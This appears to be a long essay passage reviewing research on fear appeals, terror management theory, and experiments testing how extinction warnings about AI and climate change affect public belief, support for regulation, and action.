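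Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argue that people control their fear of death by feeling that they are worthwhile members of a culture that will outlast them. *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, describes two defences that the theory predicts after a reminder of death. At first, people argue the thought away. Later, once they are no longer thinking about death, they put more effort into whatever supports their self-esteem.

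According to terror management theory, a reader of an extinction warning should first dismiss it, then respond in a way that depends on what she takes pride in. Someone proud of her public spirit may go to a council meeting, while an engineer proud of building AI may build it with more enthusiasm. But this second response relies on belonging to a culture that will outlast her, and human extinction would end every culture. The theory's usual experiments remind people of their own deaths without suggesting that their culture will end, so its prediction for human extinction is unclear.

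### The same article, two readers

Suppose that Ruth, the school secretary, and her colleague Ada read a bleak article about AI that doesn't suggest anything readers can do. Both rate the threat at 8 out of 10. Ada, who once helped win a pedestrian crossing from the council, rates her efficacy at 9, while Ruth, who has never won anything from the council, rates hers at 2. They then read an even bleaker article, and both raise their threat rating to 10. These numbers are illustrative.

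| Model | After the first article (threat 8) | After the bleaker article (threat 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation theory, 1975 version: threat × efficacy | Ruth 16, Ada 72 (out of 100) | Ruth 20, Ada 90 |
| Extended parallel process model: efficacy − threat | Ruth −6, fear control; Ada +1, danger control | Ruth −8, Ada −1; both in fear control |
| Terror management theory | Both dismiss the thought, then turn to what gives them self-esteem | The same, perhaps more strongly |

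Rogers and Witte would both expect Ada to do more than Ruth after the first article but would disagree about the second. Under Rogers's original formula, more threat always helps a little, even with Ruth. Under Witte's model, the added threat pushes Ada into fear control, and the campaign loses its best volunteer. Rogers's 1983 version is closer to Witte's model because it allows that more threat may have no effect on people with low efficacy, or may discourage them.

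Terror management theory does not use the difference between 9 and 2. If Ruth prides herself on being a good citizen and Ada on her garden, Ruth may write to the council while Ada plants bulbs.

### What happens on average

In 2015 Tannenbaum and her co-authors tested predictions from these and other theories by combining the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

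On average, the messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), so a person in the middle of the frightened group scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The messages had a much larger effect on fear itself, 1.00 standard deviations in the 71 samples where researchers measured it.

In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, calls the change small and warns against treating fear appeals as a panacea. She also says that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, but the average effect of 0.29 doesn't support that. By the conversion her team used in the paper, an effect of that size multiplies the odds of change by about 1.7, and the probability by less.

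Messages that assured people that the recommended action would work, or that they could manage it, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without this assurance. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about what happens when the assurance is missing. The weak hypothesis is that fear works less well, or doesn't work at all. The strong hypothesis is that fear backfires, leaving people further from the recommendation than if they had seen the comparison message. The averages support the weak hypothesis and contradict the strong one.

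To find conditions under which fear backfires, the team compared messages by topic, setting and medium, by the age, sex and culture of the audience, and by whether people had already begun to change. The frightened group did not do reliably worse than the comparison group in any of these conditions. Fear did backfire in some individual experiments. In one, Smalec and Klingle urged people with bulimia to seek help. The more threatening message worked far better than the milder one when it said that talking to someone would be easy (an effect of 1.40), but worse when it said that admitting the problem to a stranger would be difficult (−0.60). Witte predicts this pattern, but each figure comes from only 22 people.

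Making a message more frightening seems to bring little benefit after a certain point. In 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high fear with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This counts against Janis's expectation that terror puts people off, but it also gives campaigners no reason to warn of extinction rather than a smaller disaster. Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be had no reliable effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did. An extinction story describes the most severe outcome possible, but its readers may still doubt that it will happen to them.

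The team officially concluded that the data supported none of terror management theory's three predictions, but I would not dismiss the theory so quickly.

The averages are all in the direction the theory predicts. Messages discouraging something that supports self-esteem, such as tanning, had an average effect of −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. Messages encouraging something that supports self-esteem had a larger average effect when they mentioned death (0.39) than when they didn't (0.22). Messages that mentioned death also had larger effects when researchers measured the outcome after a delay. But some of these averages rest on only five or six samples, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the results neither prove nor refute the theory.

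### One injection or years of meetings

Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising. Drawing on earlier work, Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower effort of doing something once.

Practical reform depends mostly on repeated action. A law on AI audits needs people who will answer the consultation, come back when the legislature weakens the draft, and ask two years later whether anyone is inspecting the audits. Signing a pledge to march takes a minute. If the health results carry over, a frightening story will be better at getting people to sign a pledge than at keeping them going to meetings after they lose interest. It would still help with attendance, since the effect on repeated behaviour was positive,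 but it would favour campaigns that ask for one dramatic act.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody assigned the same behaviour to be one-time or repeated, so the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Vaccination, for example, is a single act, but it also has a well-known benefit. The researchers suggest looking for ways to present a repeated behaviour as a single one. An organiser could do this by asking for one letter before one deadline, then asking again the next time.

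Most of the studies were also short. In 194 of the 244 samples that the team could sort by delay, researchers measured outcomes on the day people received the message.

### The quarrel over efficacy

In 2018 Gerjo Kok and four other health psychologists in the Netherlands rejected the optimistic reading of this research, arguing that threat works only when efficacy is high and otherwise does nothing or backfires. They said a fair test would randomly assign people to a threatening or non-threatening message, under both high and low efficacy, and then measure their behavior. Few experiments meet all these conditions. When three of the five psychologists did an analysis in 2013, they found only six or seven suitable comparisons.

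The case for their view looks stronger for behaviour alone. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, one of several published replies, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) report that the effect on behaviour in Tannenbaum's data was 0.43 with an efficacy message and a statistically non-significant 0.14 without one. In the 2013 analysis, the effects without efficacy were −0.14 and −0.31, depending on which studies were included, and neither was significant. Brewer and colleagues conclude that fear without efficacy doesn't backfire, but the 2013 figures are too uncertain to support that conclusion, because an estimate of −0.31 from six studies could reflect chance or real harm.

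In a four-week trial with 2,149 smokers in two American cities, some had frightening pictures on their cigarette packs and others had the usual text warnings. A pack-a-day smoker would have seen the warning about 600 times. The pictures led more smokers to try to quit, and more to stop for at least a week, even though they came with no message about efficacy and no quit-line number. They seem to have worked by making people feel fear, disgust and sadness, not by changing how risky people thought smoking was.

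This result is hard for Kok's group to explain away, but it is less useful to people writing about AI. A smoker already knows what to do and that it works. She also sees the warning when she can act on it, by putting the packet away. Someone reading about rogue superintelligence has no similar step to take at that moment.

Other replies disputed how Kok's group had judged the evidence. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*, defended the experimental findings on behaviour. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, disagreed with the group about how to show causation and how much self-efficacy smokers have. Both sides eventually accepted that threats have at most small effects on people who doubt they can act, unless something raises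 their efficacy.

Researchers still disagreed about whether fear without efficacy is useless or harmful, and this matters for the claim about apocalypse stories. Such stories do more harm than silence only if something like the strong hypothesis is true of them. The weak hypothesis is enough to support the more modest claim that another kind of warning would recruit more people, and the evidence for that hypothesis is good.

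### What newer studies add

The most important later meta-analysis, by Bigsby and Albarracín, covers 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. It includes only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect was 0.31, almost the same as in the 2015 analysis. The two analyses share an author and many studies, so the later result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

The new finding is that messages had a larger effect when they said the recommended action works (0.35) than when they didn't mention whether it works (0.18). Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it). Most theorists had expected people to need both kinds of information. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), a review by members of Kok's group, had even singled out self-efficacy, the belief that one can take the action,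 as especially important.

The result may reflect how researchers design experiments more than how readers respond. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the analysis can't show what self-efficacy does alone. But if the result holds, warnings about AI face a particular difficulty. Ruth believes she can write a letter but doubts it would do any good, so telling her how easy it is to write one wouldn't help.

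In 17 comparisons from the same analysis, people were told that the recommended remedy might not work, for instance that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. These comparisons are the closest the analysis comes to testing a message that nothing can be done. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. This is only limited reassurance about bleak stories, because a condom that sometimes fails is still much better than no remedy. Such studies are rare, probably because researchers think it unethical to lower people's confidence that they can protect themselves.

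Bigsby and Albarracín also point to studies that have revived part of Janis's idea. Comparisons between groups usually suggest that more fear brings more persuasion, but researchers who follow the same person through different levels of fear find a curve. Too few studies have done this for a meta-analysis, so nobody yet knows how efficacy changes the curve.

The evidence on vaccination is less encouraging. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, of which 38 measured whether people intended to get vaccinated. Eighteen of the 38 found a significant positive effect, and four found a negligible or negative one. In one study with a negative result, Chinese adults who saw frightening COVID-19 posters were less willing to be vaccinated than those who saw posters that weren't frightening. Fear raised intentions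 in 82 per cent of the studies from non-Western countries and 35 per cent of those from Western ones.

Counting significant results is a crude method because a small study can miss a real effect. Many of the studies also compared descriptions of losses with descriptions of gains, which is not quite the same as comparing fear with no fear. Still, the review makes it hard to claim that fear never backfires. Other evidence comes from an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

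Adding advice to a warning doesn't always help, either. Moussaoui and colleagues gave 230 people, most of them in Mexico, an online Red Cross course about diseases linked to smoking, drinking, diet and inactivity. Some saw only the dangers, while others also learned how to change their habits. The groups didn't differ reliably in their intention to change. People who felt more capable of changing intended to change more, whichever version they had seen, and those who tried not to think about the danger intended to change less. The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the courses, but it suggests that people don't necessarily believe advice just because a message includes it.

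### From cigarettes to extinction

About 80 per cent of the comparisons in the 2022 analysis concerned health. Environmental messages, the closest available category to a warning about AI, had an average effect of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum's team had found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but that figure includes attitudes, which may partly explain the difference. Even the higher figure is modest, and neither analysis isolates dangers that could end civilisation. Researchers have since tested messages about a collective danger on a much larger scale, notably in an international tournament of climate interventions.

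Remedies for AI risk are also less certain than the tetanus vaccine, which doctors agree works and which protects the person who has it. Experts disagree about whether audits, a treaty or neither would prevent an AI disaster, and someone who campaigns for the right measure is no better protected than a neighbour who stays at home. What a campaigner can achieve depends on what thousands of other people do. The two large meta-analyses sorted messages by response efficacy and self-efficacy but not by collective efficacy, which probably matters most for political reform.

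Most of this evidence doesn't cover apocalypse stories that make no recommendation. Even the health messages without an efficacy statement in these experiments had a goal, such as getting people to quit smoking, so researchers could measure whether the audience moved towards it or away from it. *The Terminator* doesn't recommend anything, so a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a good response to it.

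One small experiment in Tannenbaum's collection varied who was in danger. In 1965, Powell gave men messages about a threat to the listener, his family or the nation. Stronger fear moved attitudes towards the recommendation when the threat was to the family (an effect of 0.84) and away from it when the threat was to the listener (−0.52). It made almost no difference when the threat was to the nation (0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so these results could easily be due to chance and are too weak to support a theory of extinction warnings.

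## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Since 2020, researchers and campaigners have run a few experiments in which people read or watch something about the dangers of AI and then answer questions. These experiments are more relevant to apocalypse stories than the research on cigarettes and vaccines, because they are about AI and several of the messages mention the end of humanity. Most of the experiments measure whether people believe in the danger or worry about it. Some also measure views on laws, and two included a petition that people could sign.

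### Headlines about extinction

The largest test of extinction warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three experiments on the distraction hypothesis. They preregistered each one, recording their predictions before they collected data. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

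Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text under it. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

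In the first study, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a particular problem. The researchers came to think that this "capability" question mixed up a problem's probability with its severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

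The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating. The figures in brackets are p-values, corrected for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if all 69 were false.

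| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
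| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, it also raised their belief that AI could cause immediate harm, as Price would expect if worries about AI reinforce each other. In the third study, this second rise was smaller and could be due to chance.

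The awkward result comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Their ratings were 0.42 lower, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. This is roughly what the distraction hypothesis predicts, and the reason may be that biased hiring software looks like a small problem next to human extinction.

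The third study didn't replicate the second study's fall in concern about present harms. The plausible range for its estimate, calculated from the published p-value, is about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the second study's. It was also bigger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. But it included no Britons, and rating all the dangers side by side may have reminded people that the immediate ones were serious. Overall, the results suggest that extinction headlines have no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

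In the third study, every group, even the one that had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that human extinction is roughly as significant as a wave of misinformation. Perhaps people gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, and a scale that stops at ten can't show that one disaster is thousands of times worse than another. Or perhaps they believed in the extinction scenarios only in the loose way Levy describes in people who told pollsters the world would end in 2012.

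Rating scales are also a weak test of distraction because they don't force anyone to choose. Ruth, the school secretary, can give both dangers an eight, but she has only one free evening for a council meeting. Hoes and Gilardi's 19 outcomes included three that were closer to that kind of choice: support for a petition on responsible AI development, signing a petition and, in the second study, support for AI governance. The article's main text gives no results for these three, and the researchers dropped them from the third study. The experiments are therefore good evidence about belief and concern, but they leave open whether extinction headlines made people more or less willing to act.

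### What it takes to change a belief

Other studies report much larger changes in belief, though with weaker designs. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of extinction risk, ran several. Georgiadis, in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, gave 500 people a news article or video about AI and asked the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 per cent to 20.3 per cent. In the Observatory's follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the media item. The items that raised concern most tended to come from outlets the participants trusted.

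The change was larger still at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. These attendees were not typical of the public, as their starting median of 50 per cent shows.

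None of these studies had a control group. People who answer the same question before and after watching an alarming video can guess how researchers expect their answer to change. Some will also change their answer for no particular reason.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a rough poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it about as compelling as the real arguments. In the main round, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage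 points on average. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest didn't change them.

In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. In the main round, the argument from expert opinion, which the signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* were relying on, did worst. It included the claim that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent. Since participants' initial estimates averaged 24 per cent, some may have found this reassuring.

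The form of the message can also matter. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI causing harm. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This supports Günther Anders's view that people can't mourn hundreds of thousands of strangers. It also points to a weakness in the 2023 statement, which warns of a danger to eight billion people without describing any of them.

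Researchers have tested the effect of films only indirectly. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some read neither. The researchers also varied the pictures. One group saw a Terminator, Ultron (the villain of an *Avengers* film) and the logo of Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films. Others saw household assistants, friendly robots or no picture.

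Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.41 among people who read about the end of humanity and 2.50 among those who read neither sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. The film pictures had no clear effect by themselves. But support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the household assistants with the optimistic sentence. A picture of the Terminator seems to make little difference unless the rest of the message gives people a reason to take it seriously.

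An article on the political science site Good Authority reports that killer-robot fiction had no significant effect on the general population's opinions about autonomous weapons, but a strong effect among science fiction fans. Most people who opposed the weapons gave moral or tactical reasons and didn't mention films. However, none of these researchers showed people a whole film, and a still picture or a brief reminder is a poor substitute for one.

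### From opinion to signature

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford is the most useful test of whether extinction warnings make people want a law, which is closer to practical reform than believing in the danger. She gave 1,200 Americans articles about existential risk from AI that appealed to fear, hope or both, and compared them with a control group. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. All three increased support for regulating AI, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly by making people believe that regulation would work. Fear was the main driver of support for a six-month pause in AI development. Both fear and hope made people more inclined to read and talk about the subject.

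This is the pattern that research on health warnings would predict, since it found that response efficacy matters and that fear doesn't make people turn away. It also fits a distinction between remedies, because a frightened person may just want everything to stop, while someone who thinks rules can work has a reason to support them. Roniger wrote the articles herself and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotional tone and that some of her analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. It gives limited support to the weaker version of the claim about apocalypse stories, because the frightening article did no harm compared with the control, but a different kind of warning did more to increase support for regulation.

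In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, 300 Americans answered questions before and after seeing a news item about AI risk. The share who wanted laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems rose from 24 to 39 per cent, and the share who wanted the government to enforce a pause rose from 22 to 35 per cent. After seeing the item, participants also rated themselves more likely, on a scale from 0 to 10, to vote in a referendum on a pause.

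The largest increases in this rating, 1.5 points each, came from a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and an extremely bleak *Time* article by Yudkowsky, *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down*. If bleakness alone made people give up, readers of that article should have lost interest in voting. But only about 50 people saw each item, there was again no control group, and the referendum was imaginary. The article's title also contains a demand, so the result doesn't show how people react when a writer predicts extinction and suggests no response.

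*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than intentions, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Its statements were about jobs and the economy, not extinction, but its design is the best available for studying whether and how worry leads to action.

Participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said that the future was uncertain and promised some of both kinds of policy. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

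The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 per cent. It had no significant effect on their willingness to sign any of the petitions.

The other two statements did reduce willingness to sign, by 3 points for the optimistic one and 3.5 for the balanced one, which is why the paper's subtitle says that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The balanced statement mostly reduced support for the petition to promote AI, while the optimistic one mostly reduced support for the petition to protect workers. Only the optimistic statement, then, clearly reduced support for protective measures, which is the opposite of what critics of gloomy stories would expect.

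In the sample as a whole, almost 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. The survey company wouldn't allow the link to appear straight after the question, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimists signed more often than the rest. Still, the gap is large enough to justify caution about every experiment that measures only intentions, including those on pauses and referendums.

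The effects also wore off. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had collapsed. Events like these can draw attention away from a single message. But people who follow news about AI may see such messages every week, and no one has tested the effect of repeated exposure.

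### Six themes in competition

The case for dropping extinction from public campaigns relies heavily on one message test. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

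The team used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least persuasive of the four. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most persuasive, subtract the number of times they picked it as least persuasive, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. Scores can range from −1, if people always picked the message as least persuasive, to 1, if they always picked it as most persuasive.

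The method is good at separating messages that people like about equally. On an ordinary rating scale, many people would give every message about children a nine. But the scores show only how the messages compare with each other. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Ada see four of the messages, and each message would change their chance of contacting a representative as follows.

| | No message | Jobs | Children | Weapons | Extinction |
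|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Ada | 40% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |

The extinction message nearly ends Ruth's small interest in politics, but it makes Ada 50% more likely to act. If both judge accurately how the messages affect them, they will still give identical answers, picking jobs as most persuasive and extinction as least. For each of them, jobs scores 1, extinction scores −1 and the other two messages score 0. A message could therefore come last because it puts people off, because it has no effect, or because it works well but less well than the others. To tell these apart, researchers would need a group that saw no message and some record of what people did afterwards.

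The test gives some support to the weaker version of the claim, that a different warning would recruit more people, but this support relies on people's guesses about what would persuade them. It also depends on the particular messages tested. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme, which was zero without it. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence can make a whole subject look unpersuasive.

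The paper's summary calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is slightly too strong. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. An average score can also obscure a message's effect on the people who matter most to a campaign. An extinction warning that failed to move 95 people in a hundred but turned the other five into activists would score badly and still help the campaign a great deal. Trippenbach and colleagues say in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them and others who work on AI safety to act, and suggest that people like them are unusual.

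All four authors work for organisations with an interest in how AI campaigns turn out. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper assumes that the public needs mobilising and recommends the kind of work these organisations do. But the authors also take extinction risk seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that talking about it worked. Their interest therefore gives more reason to doubt their optimism about messages on jobs and children than their pessimism about messages on extinction.

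They support the message test with two other kinds of evidence. One is their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In it, 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs, and only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The team sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and identified two as especially promising for campaigns. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, often join protests and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" feel safer at work but worry about what AI will do to society, and 60 per cent of them want more regulation. World Guardians are the larger group, at an estimated 31.2 million people compared with 20.2 million, and they already think about AI alongside war and climate change. Warnings about a danger to everybody might well appeal to them,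 but the paper doesn't report how they ranked the 18 messages.

The other kind of evidence is Google searches. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the *Statement on AI Risk* came out, but were rare even then. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

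The death of one boy seems to have led more people to search for information about rules than the warnings of hundreds of experts did, which fits the finding about identifiable victims. But Google reports searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so one very popular search makes all the others look flat. People alarmed by the 2023 statement may also have searched for something else. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting mobilisation. They also concede that they have no direct evidence for one of their main explanations, that extinction messages fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death, as terror management theory predicts.

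### Whose job it is

None of these papers reports asking people, before or after a message, how responsible they felt for dealing with AI risk. The researchers asked whether AI was dangerous, whether it would take jobs, whether laboratories should pause and whether politicians should intervene.

The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues held come closest to an answer. Participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. So a warning can give people a strong sense of duty without helping practical reform, because they may feel that their duty is to protect their own job. This makes it less certain that jobs are the best subject for a campaign, even though messages about jobs ranked first in the same team's test. It may also help explain why a gloomy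 statement about work in Battiston's experiment increased demand for intervention but not the number of willing signatories.

People can't protect themselves from extinction by retraining. The only possible responses are political or technical, which could in principle make extinction a better subject for collective action, but could also lead people to leave the problem to someone else. Georgiadis reports that participants tended to see institutions as important in dealing with existential threats, and that those who had become more aware of the risk widely supported a role for government in regulating AI. People who intend to press the government would give that answer, but so would people who have decided that AI is now the government's problem. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to ask participants what they think they themselves ought to do.

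These experiments test only the early links. A warning about extinction can make people believe in the danger a little more, and there is no consistent sign that it makes them care less about present harms. It may also increase support for regulation or a pause for at least an hour. The evidence on efficacy comes mostly from Roniger's dissertation, and the best evidence on action comes from statements about jobs.

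All of these experiments would miss people who disengage by not reading. The online survey participants had volunteered, usually for money, and Battiston's participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. At home, a person who finds the end of the world too upsetting or too silly can close the page after the headline. If apocalypse stories mainly cause disengagement this way, the experiments would have missed their main effect.

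## Experiments with messages about climate catastrophe

Climate researchers have tested warnings on far more people than anyone has tested with messages about AI. Climate change, unlike lung cancer, is also a collective danger, and cutting emissions takes decades of taxes, standards and subsidies that voters have to accept. Some climate researchers measure actions as well as opinions by counting letters, donations or pages of tedious work, so their experiments are most useful for studying whether people who care about a danger do something about it.

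### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some participants read that 99 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Others wrote a letter for a child to open as an adult, or read about recent disasters in their own country. A control group read a passage of literature.

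The intervention most like an apocalypse story was a text in what the team called a "doom and gloom" style. An excerpt reproduced by Resilience, an environmental website, tells readers who worry only about polar bears and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

The researchers measured four outcomes. The last was how many pages of a dull task people would complete, up to eight. They had to pick out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

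| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect of the doom-and-gloom text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making the danger feel closer (+2.3%) | No fall on average |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Letter to a child (+2.6%) | No fall on average, but a fall among doubters |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online (yes or no) | Doom-and-gloom text (+12.1%) | The largest rise |
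| Pages of tree-planting work (0–8) | None did better than the control group | Apparently fewer pages |

Gloomy messages seem to lead people to talk more and work less, which would support critics of apocalypse stories. But the interventions that lowered planting also took the longest, and this may explain some of the drop, because people who have just spent several minutes on a writing exercise have less patience left for checking numbers.

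After the team adjusted for the time people had spent, some interventions still reduced planting, but five now increased it, including the message about scientific agreement and an appeal to patriotism. The doom-and-gloom text wasn't one of the five. This analysis was exploratory, and it can't fully solve the problem, because the researchers didn't decide how long each person took. People who linger over a text may also be more likely to finish eight pages of numbers. A better test would give every group an activity of the same length.

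Vlasceanu and her co-authors suggest another possible explanation, that vivid consequences made planting a tree look futile. This is the all-or-nothing argument again, with low response efficacy as the reason people don't act. Yet two of the four interventions that clearly lowered planting, the letter and an invitation to "join in" with fellow citizens, weren't meant to frighten anyone, so fear can't fully explain the drop. People also don't seem to have thought that sharing a post was enough, since those who were willing to share planted more trees than those who weren't, whichever intervention they had received.

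Supporting a policy is closer to practical reform than planting trees is. The gloomy text lowered support for measures such as carbon taxes among people whose initial belief in climate change ranged from very low to about 65 out of 100. Most participants were more convinced than that, and the average was 85.7. The team estimated these initial beliefs statistically because it hadn't asked about them beforehand.

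The experiment has the same weakness as the AI studies. Almost 84,000 people completed it, but the researchers dropped everyone who failed two attention checks or a practice round of the number task, so anyone who responded to doom and gloom by skimming the rest of the survey was likely to be excluded.

Belief was a poor predictor of effort. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (2024), Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues looked at the control groups in 60 of the countries. Participants on the political left scored 80.7 for belief in climate change and those on the right scored 74.2, but they completed almost the same number of pages in the tree-planting task, 5.02 and 5.09. However, trees are popular with nearly everyone, and the two groups did differ in their support for climate policy.

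### Imagining a disaster that can be prevented

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues tested 17 strategies on 7,624 American adults. They asked how much people intended to take seven individual actions, such as eating vegan meals, and five collective actions, such as volunteering.

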